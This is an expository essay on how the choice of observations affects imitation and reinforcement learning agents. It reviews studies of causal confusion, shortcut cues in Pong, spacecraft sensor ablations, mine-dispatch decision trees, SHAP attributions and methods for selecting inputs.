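The clearest examples come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions and receives no reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the windscreen view and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well in the recordings, and the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives by itself, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian.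 The second network has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by giving imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input. They used two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts tend to repeat their actions, so this number helps to predict the next one. The imitators with the extra input matched the expert's recorded actions closely, including in recordings they hadn't trained on. In Pong they matched them better than the imitators without it. But when they had to play, they earned less reward. They either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

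The paper also reports results from an earlier driving study by Wang and others, set in a realistic video-game city. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). When driving, however, it went about half as far as the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the policy that received less information did better on every measure of actual driving.

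A designer who compares policies by their accuracy on recorded data would therefore choose the wrong one. The usual test for overfitting, trying a model on data it hasn't seen, reveals weights that fit noise. It doesn't reveal that a policy relies on the brake light, because the light is just as good a predictor in new recordings of the same expert. The difference between the policies appears only when a policy's own actions determine what it observes next.

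More recent work has not found a general remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of the problem, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and robot policies that repeat their last action. It notes that some researchers reject the causal explanation and attribute the problem to the change in the data once the policy is in control. Each form has so far needed its own fix, unless the expert provides corrections during training, which is laborious. The paper also describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

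A policy that receives a full set of inputs can fail for reasons other than the extra observations. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot policy succeeded in only 2% of attempts when it received every available observation. The paper attributes this partly to irrelevant data and partly to a lack of training with the complete set, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

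Reinforcement learning gives some protection against misleading cues, but only those that fail during training, because the agent experiences the results of its own actions. A car that brakes only when the brake light is on will crash during training and lose reward. One of de Haan and colleagues' comparisons supports this. GAIL, an imitation method that practises in the environment, learned equally well with and without the previous action as an input, although it needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper.

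### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that receive a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball. They then converted each network into a decision tree. The tree for Pong chose moves largely from the distance between the two paddles and used little information about the ball.

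This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of a game against a random player and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. They also noticed that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable signal than the ball.

To test the explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but changed nothing else, so the opponent kept playing and the ball stayed in view. Both the object-based agents and ordinary deep agents trained on the screen image fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also produced importance maps for the deep agents, a post hoc method that highlights the parts of the screen that influence a decision. These maps marked both paddles and the ball as important, which looked reasonable but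 did not reveal that the agents could not play without seeing the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In the original game, it scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the object-based agent with all inputs and 16.4 for the deep agent. The maximum is 21, and random play scores about −21. The researchers had also removed other inputs, such as colours, so the scores don't isolate the effect of removing the opponent, but they do show that an agent can play well without observing it.

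Hiding the paddle did not reduce the agents' reward in the game they trained on. This meets the previous section's condition for hiding an input without losing reward, since agents can play well from the ball alone. The original agents' returns did not reveal a problem either, because the extra input hurt performance only when the game changed. Following the paddle earned almost as much reward as following the ball could, so the agents would have had little incentive to change even with longer training in the same game.

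Removing an input fixes this kind of problem only if someone knows which input to remove. Here the designers had a clue from the readable tree, and they knew that the ball was what mattered. Changing the reward can also work. In another experiment, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, and those agents did not rely on the opponent.

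### Three sensors for inspecting a spacecraft

In the next study, all the extra inputs were accurate and relevant to the task, but one of them usually made the trained policies worse.

In *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025) trained agents to fly a small simulated spacecraft around a larger one and inspect its surface. The surface is a sphere with 99 points, and the agent inspects a point by viewing it while it is sunlit. Every ten seconds the agent chooses whether to fire a thruster in either direction along each of three axes. An episode ends when the agent has inspected all 99 points, comes too close to the other craft, drifts more than 800 metres away or reaches the time limit of about 3.4 hours.

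The agent always observes its own position and velocity, six numbers in total, and can also have up to three optional sensors. The count sensor gives the number of points inspected so far, and the Sun-angle sensor gives the direction of the Sun. The uninspected-points sensor gives the direction of a cluster of points the agent hasn't inspected yet. Van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues (2023) introduced the task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection Using Illumination* and gave their agent all three sensors. According to Hamilton and colleagues, developers had added sensors one after another in search of a good baseline and had never removed any.

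For each of the eight combinations, Hamilton and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds for five million steps and tested every final policy on 100 episodes. The agent earns 0.1 for each new point it inspects and loses 1 for a collision. In the tests, it also loses 0.1 for each metre per second of velocity change its thrusters produce, which is the study's measure of fuel use. An episode counts as a success only if the agent inspects every point. The figures are interquartile means, the averages of the middle half of the results.

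| Optional sensors | Reward | Success rate | Points inspected | Fuel (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 0.83 | 98.7 | 13.6 |
| Count | 3.26 | 0.04 | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| Sun angle | 7.55 | 0.16 | 90.9 | 8.2 |
| Uninspected points | 8.21 | 0.58 | 96.3 | 9.5 |
| Count, Sun angle | 3.22 | 0.00 | 85.8 | 52.8 |
| Count, uninspected points | 8.70 | 0.28 | 92.4 | 4.8 |
| Sun angle, uninspected points | 9.32 | 0.71 | 98.3 | 3.2 |
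| All three | 8.98 | 0.48 | 96.8 | 5.2 |

Adding the count sensor to four of these sets lowered the success rate every time and the reward in three cases. The reward rose only when the count sensor was paired with the uninspected-points sensor alone, because fuel use fell by half, which more than made up for the missed points. An agent with all three sensors could ignore the count, so the drop from 9.32 to 8.98 must come from training and not from the information itself.

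A sensor's effect depended on which others were present. The Sun-angle sensor raised both reward and success when the agent also had the uninspected-points sensor, and lowered both when it didn't. Someone who tested the Sun-angle sensor by itself would have rejected it, even though it was one of the two sensors in the best-scoring set. Removing each sensor in turn from the full set would have given the right answer here, but the four-cell grid in the previous section shows that this method can also mislead.

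The agents with no optional sensors had the highest success rate, 0.83, although they could not observe where the Sun was or which points were still uninspected. They used about four times as much fuel as the best-scoring set. An operator might prefer them if every point matters and fuel is plentiful. In the study's reward, however, the extra 10 metres per second of fuel use counts as much as about 10 missed points, so they score well below the agents with the Sun-angle and uninspected-points sensors.

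Some of the differences in fuel may come from how the agents trained. Van Wijk and colleagues found that a heavy fuel penalty from the start taught the agent to end episodes early, while a light one led it to ignore fuel. Training therefore begins with a penalty one-hundredth as large as the one in the tests. The penalty rises slightly after each round of training in which the agent inspects more than 90% of the points on average, and falls if the average drops below 80%. At the rate given in the paper, an agent must spend almost three million of its five million training steps above 90% to reach the full penalty. Agents that learn the inspection task early thus get much more practice at saving fuel.

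This could explain part of the count sensor's poor results. The two sets that used more than 50 metres per second of fuel inspected 91% and 87% of the points in the tests, so those agents may have spent much of their training with almost no fuel penalty. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because agents with only the Sun angle also inspected about 92% of the points but used a seventh as much fuel as agents with only the count. The paper doesn't report how the penalty changed during training for each set or establish why the count sensor was harmful.

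In the learning curves, almost any sensor sped up learning during the first million steps, and the uninspected-points sensor helped most. But agents with some sensor sets that included the count sensor stopped improving by two million steps. A designer who judged the sensors by a short training run could have concluded that the count was useful.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the best-scoring pair of sensors and changed only the point of view, for example by giving the other craft's position relative to the agent. The agent received the same information in a different form, and the average reward stayed between 9.28 and 9.38. Adding or removing sensors had much larger effects.

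Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) report in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* that the study's additional sensors were unnecessary for inspecting all the points but gave more fuel-efficient policies and faster learning. This summary is accurate for the uninspected-points sensor but omits that the count sensor roughly quadrupled fuel use when it was the only addition.

The sensors also affected how much the agents' behaviour varied. Hamilton and colleagues show example flights by agents trained from different seeds. Two agents without optional sensors started from the same place, inspected every point and used similar amounts of fuel, but took very different paths. Agents with the Sun-angle and uninspected-points sensors flew more similar paths, moving outwards and then circling clockwise. The paper shows only a few flights and does not measure the variation. Operators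 might find agents that fly alike easier to anticipate, but the study did not measure readability, and every policy in it was a neural network.

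## Why a policy with fewer inputs is easier to read

A memoryless policy assigns one action to each observation the agent can receive, so a table with one row per observation describes it completely. Every extra input multiplies the number of rows. With *n* yes-or-no sensors there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible observations, and a decision tree that treats each one separately contains 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 questions. The number of deterministic policies grows much faster. It is |*A*|<sup>|*O*|</sup>, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*O*| is the number of observations.

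| Yes-or-no inputs | Rows in the table | Most questions a tree can need | Possible policies with two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup> |

A good policy may be much shorter than its table. If only one of ten sensors matters, the policy only needs to check that sensor. But most possible policies have no short description. In any notation there are fewer than 2<sup>1014</sup> descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the policies on ten sensors can have one. That limit is about 127 characters of plain text, which anyone can read. With 20 sensors, the same calculation gives about 131,000 characters, the length of a short novel. A training method with no preference for simple rules will therefore tend to produce long ones, and removing inputs limits how long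 they can get.

### Irrelevant inputs in the rule

An agent can react to an irrelevant input without losing any reward, so training on reward alone may leave that input in the policy. If the agent in the four-cell grid had a thermometer, it could go right from the top-left cell in warm weather and down in cold weather and still earn the best possible return, because the two routes to the goal are equally short. Written as a decision tree, this policy needs three questions, about the column, the row and the temperature, while an equally good policy needs only the question about the column. A reader would correctly conclude that the agent reacts to temperature, but might waste time looking for a reason. Training can't produce this policy if the agent has no thermometer.

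Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, found the same problem on a larger scale when they looked for ways to dispatch trucks in an open-pit mine. Some shovels load trucks with ore, which has to go to an ore stockpile, and others load them with waste, which has to go to a waste dump. An empty truck can go to any shovel. Trucks queue at busy shovels, stockpiles and dumps, so the dispatcher tries to keep waiting times short.

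The researchers modelled seven mines with between 4 and 80 trucks and searched for policies that maximise the total load delivered in a shift of 200 time units. Travelling, loading and unloading take random amounts of time. To keep the model manageable, they gave every truck the same capacity and assumed that the distance to a shovel or dump doesn't depend on where the truck comes from.

The full state includes the number of trucks on their way to each shovel and dump, the number queuing there, and some bookkeeping variables of the simulation program. Budde and colleagues define a function ω that maps each state to an observation by keeping the variables they mark as observable and discarding the rest. For each shovel and dump they kept two. One is a yes-or-no flag that shows whether a truck there is ready to leave. The other, which they call stress, measures how busy the place is:

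$$\text{stress} = \min(\text{trucks on the way} + \text{trucks in the queue},\ \text{cap})$$

In the largest mine, the numbers of trucks travelling to a shovel and queuing at it can form 3,321 combinations. With a cap of 5, for instance, stress has only six possible values. The cap differs from place to place and depends on travel and loading times.

The map has to satisfy one condition. If *A*(*s*) is the set of actions available in state *s*, then states that share an observation must offer the same actions:

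$$\omega(s_1) = \omega(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; A(s_1) = A(s_2)$$

The flag has to stay visible because otherwise the policy could order a truck to leave a shovel where no truck is ready. This condition concerns only which actions are available, so it is much weaker than the condition for hiding an input without losing performance, which also concerns which action is best. It guarantees that the dispatcher can carry out the policy, but not that the policy is good.

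### From 269 nodes to three

Budde and colleagues searched for policies with two methods. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it over many simulated shifts, up to three million in this study. Lightweight strategy sampling tests randomly chosen policies without any learning, and represents each policy by a random 32-bit number. Whenever a truck needs an order, the program combines this number with the current observation, scrambles the result with a hash function, and uses the output to pick one of the available actions. The same number and observation always give the same action, so each number defines a complete deterministic policy. The program simulates 1,000 or 10,000 of these policies, discards the worse half, simulates the rest twice as often, and repeats until one policy is left.

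Both methods produce memoryless policies. The best possible dispatcher would also consider the time left in the shift, so even the policies with "full" observations lack some useful information.

To get a readable version, the researchers ran the winning policy in simulation, recorded each situation and the action the policy chose, and removed duplicates. They passed the resulting table to dtControl, a tool that learns decision trees. The tree covers only the situations that arose in the simulations.

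The simplest mine has one shovel, two dumps and five trucks. With every variable visible, the tree for the sampled policy had 269 nodes. It tested how many trucks were on the road and in the queues, and even the program counter of the dump process, which records the current step in that part of the simulation program and should not affect where to send a truck. With only the selected observables, the tree had three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. Both actions send trucks to the dump closest to the shovel, but one applies at the start of the shift and the other afterwards.

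The sampling method probably explains much of this difference. Because the hash function scrambles everything the policy observes, a change in any visible variable can change the action, whether or not the variable matters. A sampled policy always sends trucks to the closer of two dumps only if the hash happens to produce that choice in every situation. Among 1,000 sampled policies, about 31 would do so on average if there were five situations, and about one if there were ten. With 30 situations, the chance of finding even one among the 1,000 is about one in a million.

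Budde and colleagues consider the closest-dump rule best for this mine, and a policy that observes the full state could also follow it. Most of the 269 nodes therefore describe arbitrary departures from this simple rule. A training method that favours consistent choices might have produced a much smaller tree from the same inputs.

The selected observables also gave a short tree for a mine with four trucks, six shovels and five dumps. Under that policy, the trucks start at one ore shovel, carry their loads to one ore dump and return to the same shovel. Budde and colleagues call the tree simplistic, but an operator can see at once that it leaves five shovels idle and ask whether that makes sense.

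Most of the reduction in policy size came from the choice of inputs, and turning the policies into trees contributed little. The trees had slightly fewer nodes than the policies' tables had rows when everything was visible, and no fewer with the selected observables.

### What the trucks carried

A short rule would not be worth using if the trucks delivered much less under it. Budde and colleagues estimated the load under each policy for both sets of inputs, with a 1% margin of error. They also searched for policies that deliver as little as possible, to see how much the methods influenced the load. The selected observables mainly improved these minimising policies, and the researchers describe no comparable change in the highest loads. With either set of inputs, the best policies from strategy sampling delivered significantly more than random dispatching.

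Random dispatching was hard to beat, however, with loads closer to the highest that the researchers found than to the lowest. Q-learning did not do significantly better than random, and in three cases its minimising policy delivered a larger load than its maximising policy. Q-learning produced smaller trees than sampling did, but a small tree can simply mean that training failed. Some of its minimising policies contained no choices at all because it had learned nothing about the situations involved.

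If random orders come close to the best known result, hiding information from the dispatcher can't lower performance far below that result. The mine is therefore a lenient test of how restricting observations affects performance. The true maximum is also unknown. Even with a related objective that was easier to calculate, an exact method could handle only the three smallest mines and ran out of memory on the others.

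The comparison also involves more than a change in the number of inputs, because the researchers recoded some inputs as well as removing others. People who understood the mine designed a new variable, stress, by adding two counts and capping the sum. The researchers warn that choosing good features always requires care and a good understanding of the problem. Only deleting variables might not have produced trees as small or policies as good.

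### Sharing credit among correlated inputs

Fewer inputs can also help people who keep a neural network and explain it post hoc. Many of them use attribution methods, which give each input a number for its influence on a decision. A common one is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the current values of the inputs one at a time. With *n* inputs there are *n*! possible orders, and the attribution for input *j* in situation *s* is an average over all of them:

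$$\phi_j(s) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} \Bigl( f_{B_o + j}(s) - f_{B_o}(s) \Bigr)$$

Here *B<sub>o</sub>* is the set of inputs that come before *j* in the order *o*, and *B<sub>o</sub>* + *j* is the same set with *j* added. For any set *S* of inputs, *f<sub>S</sub>*(*s*) is the policy's average output when the inputs in *S* have their current values and the others vary. The expression in brackets is therefore the change in that average when *j* is also fixed at its current value. The attributions add up to the difference between the policy's output in this situation and its average output.

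Correlated inputs make these numbers hard to interpret. Suppose an air compressor's controller adds together the effects of two independent inputs, the tank pressure and a forecast of demand. At some moment, the pressure contributes 0.4 to the controller's output and the forecast 0.6. Now suppose the controller also receives a second forecast that always equals the first, but behaves exactly as before.

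One way to define *f<sub>S</sub>* is to average over situations that match the known inputs. Revealing either forecast then also reveals the other, so whichever is revealed first gets all the credit. Each forecast gets 0.3 when averaged over all orders. Pressure still gets 0.4 and now ranks first, although the controller's behaviour hasn't changed.

Another common definition samples the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. The attributions then depend on how the network combines the two forecasts. If it uses only one, that forecast gets 0.6 and the other gets 0. If it doubles the effect of one and subtracts the effect of the other, they get 1.2 and −0.6, and a reader might think that the second forecast lowered the output. These two networks always behave identically, because the two forecasts are always equal. If the network receives only one forecast, both definitions give it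 0.6.

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to agents that control a simulated compressed-air system based on measurements from a tool factory. Each agent observes the tank pressure, the current level of each compressor and one or more forecasts of demand at five-second intervals. On the recorded demand of a representative day, the trained agent used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller. For the full three-compressor system, the researchers trained agents with one, three or five forecasts, or five, seven or nine inputs in total.

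In every version, pressure had the largest average attribution. The first forecast usually came next, and later forecasts added little. With three or five forecasts, however, some compressor levels had attributions similar to those of some forecasts. In the version with three, SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the first forecast. A sensitivity analysis of the same agent, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, ranked the forecast higher.

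Bezold and colleagues suggest that interactions between the inputs caused the overlap. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that forecasts five seconds apart are probably very similar in the factory, so an agent could rely on many different combinations of them.

The researchers then applied SHAP to the agent with three forecasts after only five training iterations, before it had learned to control the system. This time the same compressor's level ranked above every other input, including pressure. Bezold and colleagues call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are informative only when an agent has learned a plausible policy. They present the result as an illustration and did not repeat the test on the other versions.

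SHAP may still have described the barely trained network accurately, since such a network can react strongly to almost any input. But an engineer who took the attribution as evidence of what the task requires, and used it to decide which inputs to keep, could remove the pressure reading. Starting with fewer inputs leaves fewer irrelevant ones for an untrained network to react to, but the ranking still does not show which inputs the task requires.

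### Coarser observations and users' predictions

A small tree or a clear ranking of inputs is only indirect evidence that people understand a policy. A more direct test is to ask people to predict what an agent will do. The varied flight paths of the spacecraft agents without optional sensors suggest that having fewer inputs doesn't always make an agent easier to predict.

*ATA* (2025) includes a test of this kind. Its method, Abstract-Train-Abstract (ATA), coarsens an agent's observations before training and groups them further afterwards. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives a small example of such coarsening. Two inputs each range from 0 to 0.5, and cutting both ranges into five equal intervals produces 25 boxes. The state (0.35, 0.25) falls in the box where the first input is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the second is between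 0.2 and 0.3.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) describes how to train an agent on such boxes. The neural network receives the ends of the intervals instead of the exact values, but its action still affects the exact state. In the example, the network gets four numbers instead of two, but they can form only 25 combinations. All states in a box give the network the same input, so a deterministic policy must choose the same action for all of them. The method assumes that a trained controller would usually choose the same action for nearby states anyway. If the best action changes within a box, the agent may lose some return.

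Coarsening shortens the table without removing any input entirely. With two actions, the 25 boxes allow 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, deterministic policies. Intervals half as wide would give 100 boxes and about 10<sup>30</sup> policies.

ATA explains its agents with abstract policy graphs, which *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. Each node stands for a group of states, and the arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another under its policy. A reader can trace the most likely routes, look for loops, and check whether the agent's behaviour depends on a particular input. The graph also shows where the agent's actions tend to lead, while a decision tree shows which action it takes.

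The graph is accurate only if the agent acts the same way throughout each group. A network that reacts to tiny differences in its inputs may take different actions in two states that the graph treats as one. An agent trained on boxes can't react to differences within a box, and ATA then groups boxes that lead to the same action. Its graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those of the best earlier method, with rewards that the paper calls "competitive". In the user study, the accuracy of people's predictions improved by 35.7% on average.

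These results support the idea that coarser observations can help people, but ATA also changes how the graph groups states, so coarser inputs may explain only part of the improvement. The fidelity figure is the largest gain, not the average, and "competitive" rewards could still be somewhat lower. If the 35.7% improvement for users is relative, its absolute size depends on how accurately they predicted actions to begin with. Their accuracy would rise from 50% to 68%, for example, but from 20% to only 27%.

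Grouping states can help people understand a policy even when the agent's inputs stay the same. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) built graphs for agents on five tasks, but grouped the states only after training and described the groups in user-defined terms. With these graphs, people interpreted the policies accurately 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The agents observed as much as before, so the benefit came entirely from the explanation. Some of ATA's benefit may also come from how it explains the policy.

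### Two inputs or eight

To isolate how the number of inputs affects a reader, researchers have to keep the model's outputs the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments that did this, with 3,800 participants. The model in these experiments predicts apartment prices and takes no actions, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

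In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Most of them had help from a linear model that used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. For the ten ordinary apartments in the test, the two models gave the same predictions after rounding.

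The two-input model was short enough to memorise. It added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this formula gave estimates closer to the model's prediction for a new apartment even before they saw that prediction, perhaps because they had learned the weights.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict, which is a direct test of simulatability. People who could see the two-input model guessed most accurately, while those who could see the eight-input model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average. The researchers had predicted the advantage of the visible two-input model, but they noticed the poor results for the visible eight-input model only afterwards.

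Correlated inputs may have added to the confusion. The eight-input model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants thought the negative weight was a mistake. It makes sense only in combination with the other weights, so a reader who sees the whole formula can still misunderstand it.

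Being able to predict the model did not lead people to make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions. But those who could see the two-input model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-input model with its weights hidden.

The experiments also tested whether people could detect errors. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-input formula values it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The number of inputs had no strong effect on error detection.

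In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Seeing the model's weights made no significant difference to how well they then corrected its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that guessing the model's prediction had influenced people's own estimates.

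The researchers tested the distraction explanation in a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, and some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the researchers found no significant difference when there was one. This fits their explanation and suggests that a readable policy may need a separate alert for unusual situations.

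The participants were members of the public who judged single predictions and did not have to foresee where a series of actions would lead. An engineer inspecting a robot's policy has more training and probably more time. The experiments still show that people can predict a model's output well but be bad at noticing when it is wrong.

The researchers did use the readable model to find errors. They saw from its weights how much it added for each bathroom and designed the unusual apartments to exploit this weakness, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They were searching the whole formula for faults, whereas the participants were trying to price one apartment at a time.

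## Ways to choose which observations to keep

The most thorough way to choose inputs is exhaustive ablation, which means training agents with every combination of inputs and comparing the results. Hamilton and colleagues could do this because their spacecraft had only three optional sensors, which form eight combinations. With *k* optional inputs there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, and each needs several runs because training results vary by chance. Ten optional inputs would take 10,240 runs at ten runs per combination.

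Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Data-Driven Optimization of Tactile Sensor Configurations for Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*. Their simulated robot hand has 92 touch sensors and must turn objects to a target position. They first used their knowledge of the hand to cut the number of sensors to 21. For example, they removed 30 sensors on the back of the hand, which objects almost never touched, and merged neighbours that nearly always responded together. With 21 sensors, the hand kept 93% of its original performance at turning a block. But 21 sensors still allow 2,097,152 combinations, and a training run takes about 24 hours, so running each combination once on a single machine would take about 5,700 years.

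The researchers therefore tested only 20 more combinations. They designed ten themselves, such as all the sensors on one finger, and chose the other ten because a statistical model's predictions for them were the least certain. They then used Lasso to fit a linear formula in which each sensor raises or lowers the success rate by a fixed amount, with a penalty that pushes small amounts to zero. In the fitted formula, fourteen sensors raised the success rate. Agents with only these fourteen did not perform significantly worse than agents with all 21 on any of five tasks.

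All four middle-finger sensors had negative weights, and Guo and colleagues conclude that these sensors harm training. The evidence is mixed. On the block task, agents with only the seven sensors that had zero or negative weights reached 68.0% of the full hand's performance, compared with 67.3% for agents without any touch sensors, so the seven seem to have neither helped nor harmed there. With a capsule that the agents had not trained on, the figures were 46.7% with the seven sensors and 57.7% without any, which suggests harm. The individual weights are also uncertain, because the researchers estimated 21 weights and a constant from only 22 results. The formula also adds up the sensors' separate effects, so it can't represent a sensor whose value depends on another.

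### A compass and a charger

Suppose a robot in a north–south corridor has to turn left or right to reach a charger. A compass shows whether the robot is facing north or south, and a map shows whether the charger is to the east or west. The four cases are equally likely, and the robot earns 1 for turning towards the charger and 0 otherwise. It also has a spare compass that always gives the same reading as the first.

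| Inputs | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Either compass, or both | 0.5 |
| Map | 0.5 |
| Map and either compass | 1 |
| Map and both compasses | 1 |

A designer who starts with no inputs and tests each one alone will find that none of them helps. The robot can't use the map without knowing which way it is facing, and it can't use a compass without knowing where the charger is. Starting with the map and one compass and removing each separately correctly shows that the robot needs both, because either removal halves the reward.

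When the agent has all three inputs, removing either compass doesn't lower the reward, but removing both compasses cuts it in half. The two coordinates of the four-cell grid have the same problem. The safe procedure is to remove one input, then test the others again. For *k* inputs, this takes at most *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + 1 training runs, or 232 for 21 inputs, if each test needs only one run. It doesn't always find the best set. It also starts with agents that receive every input, so if distractors ruin training, as 50 of them did for the reacher, removing one input at a time may make no visible difference.

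### Adding groups and scrambling inputs

*Observation Space Matters* (Kim and Ha, 2020) presents an early automatic method that both adds and removes inputs. The search starts with a simulated robot's raw sensors, such as its joint angles. In each round, it adds a group of related inputs, such as the positions of all the body parts, and trains an agent, usually for 200,000 steps. It keeps the group only if the average reward over the training run improves. Adding whole groups lets the search find inputs that matter only together, as long as they belong to the same group.

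After accepting a group, the search removes individual inputs with a dropout-permutation test. It trains another policy while randomly blanking some inputs (dropout), so that the policy does not depend too much on any one. It then replaces one input at a time with random values from that input's usual range and measures the score. If the score rises or barely falls, the search deletes the input. This test takes little compute because it uses the same trained policy for every input.

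The test measures only which observations that policy uses. If the robot in the corridor has learned to read only the first compass, scrambling that compass's readings halves the reward, even though a retrained robot could use the spare compass just as well.

The result also depends on how often training blanks inputs. Kim and Ha tried the test on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They added its horizontal position as an input, knowing that this slowed learning. At a dropout rate of 10%, scrambling the position raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the test correctly marked it for removal. At 1%, scrambling it lowered the score from 2,685 to 983, which made it look essential. Kim and Ha chose 10%, but a policy trained at that rate is much weaker than one trained normally and may use its inputs differently.

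On three of four tasks, agents learned at least as fast with the inputs the search selected as with the raw sensors or the benchmark's default inputs. On HalfCheetah, the search missed a smaller set that worked better, which Kim and Ha attribute to its tendency to keep redundant inputs. Repeated searches also gave different results. On Hopper, nine of ten selected the body's velocity and four selected the positions of the body parts. None selected the sensors that detect contact with the ground, although engineers often consider these important for walking robots. Training for fewer than 100,000 steps per round saved time, but agents learned much more slowly with the resulting inputs.

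Few of the inputs that Kim and Ha expected to be harmful actually were. Adding a clock, the previous action or random numbers had no noticeable effect on Hopper's learning. However, Kim and Ha measured learning speed, not readability, and a search that allows redundant inputs is poorly suited to producing short rules.

### Ten patches of an image

With camera images, the useful pixels change from moment to moment, so a fixed list of inputs to keep doesn't work. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built agents that choose a few parts of each image to act on. The agent shrinks the image to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches. For each patch, a formula with learned weights (self-attention) distributes a total score of 1 among all the patches. The agent then selects the ten patches with the highest summed scores and passes only their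 positions, 20 numbers in all, to a small neural network with memory. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters.

Ordinary gradient training can't handle the all-or-nothing step of picking the top ten, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm. In a car-racing game, they tested 256 candidate agents per round, on 16 episodes each. Reaching the target score of 900 took up to 1,000 rounds, or about four million episodes.

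The final agent scored 914 on average, compared with 865 for PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The patches it chose were mostly along the edges of the road. When the researchers added black bars to the sides of the screen without retraining, the agent still scored 900, while PPO fell to 615.

The agent was easier to distract when the change resembled something it had learned to follow. For example, it crossed over to a fake lane drawn beside the real one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the background with random noise and trained a new agent from scratch. Its ten patches all lay on the noise, yet it scored 577 with what they call a "noise-avoiding policy". The agent was probably locating the road by finding where there was no noise, although the highlighted patches would suggest to a viewer that it ignored the road.

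This is possible because the agent uses every patch in the image to choose the ten whose positions it passes to the part that steers. The ten chosen patches therefore don't show everything that affects the agent's actions.

### Testing whether a mask shows what a policy uses

Many researchers have inferred an agent's strategy from maps of its attention. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects examples, including a claim that a Breakout agent had learned the value of shooting the ball through a tunnel, based on its attention moving to the tunnel's end. Such a map can suggest an explanation, but testing it requires changing the image and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Without that test, a map can mislead. The importance maps for the Pong agents in an earlier section highlighted the ball, but those agents could not play without seeing the opponent.

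One test is to remove whatever the attention map marks as unimportant. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) set all attention weights below a tenth of the largest to zero in four Atari games. The agents scored as well as before, so the remaining regions contained enough information to play. The test doesn't show that the agents needed every remaining region.

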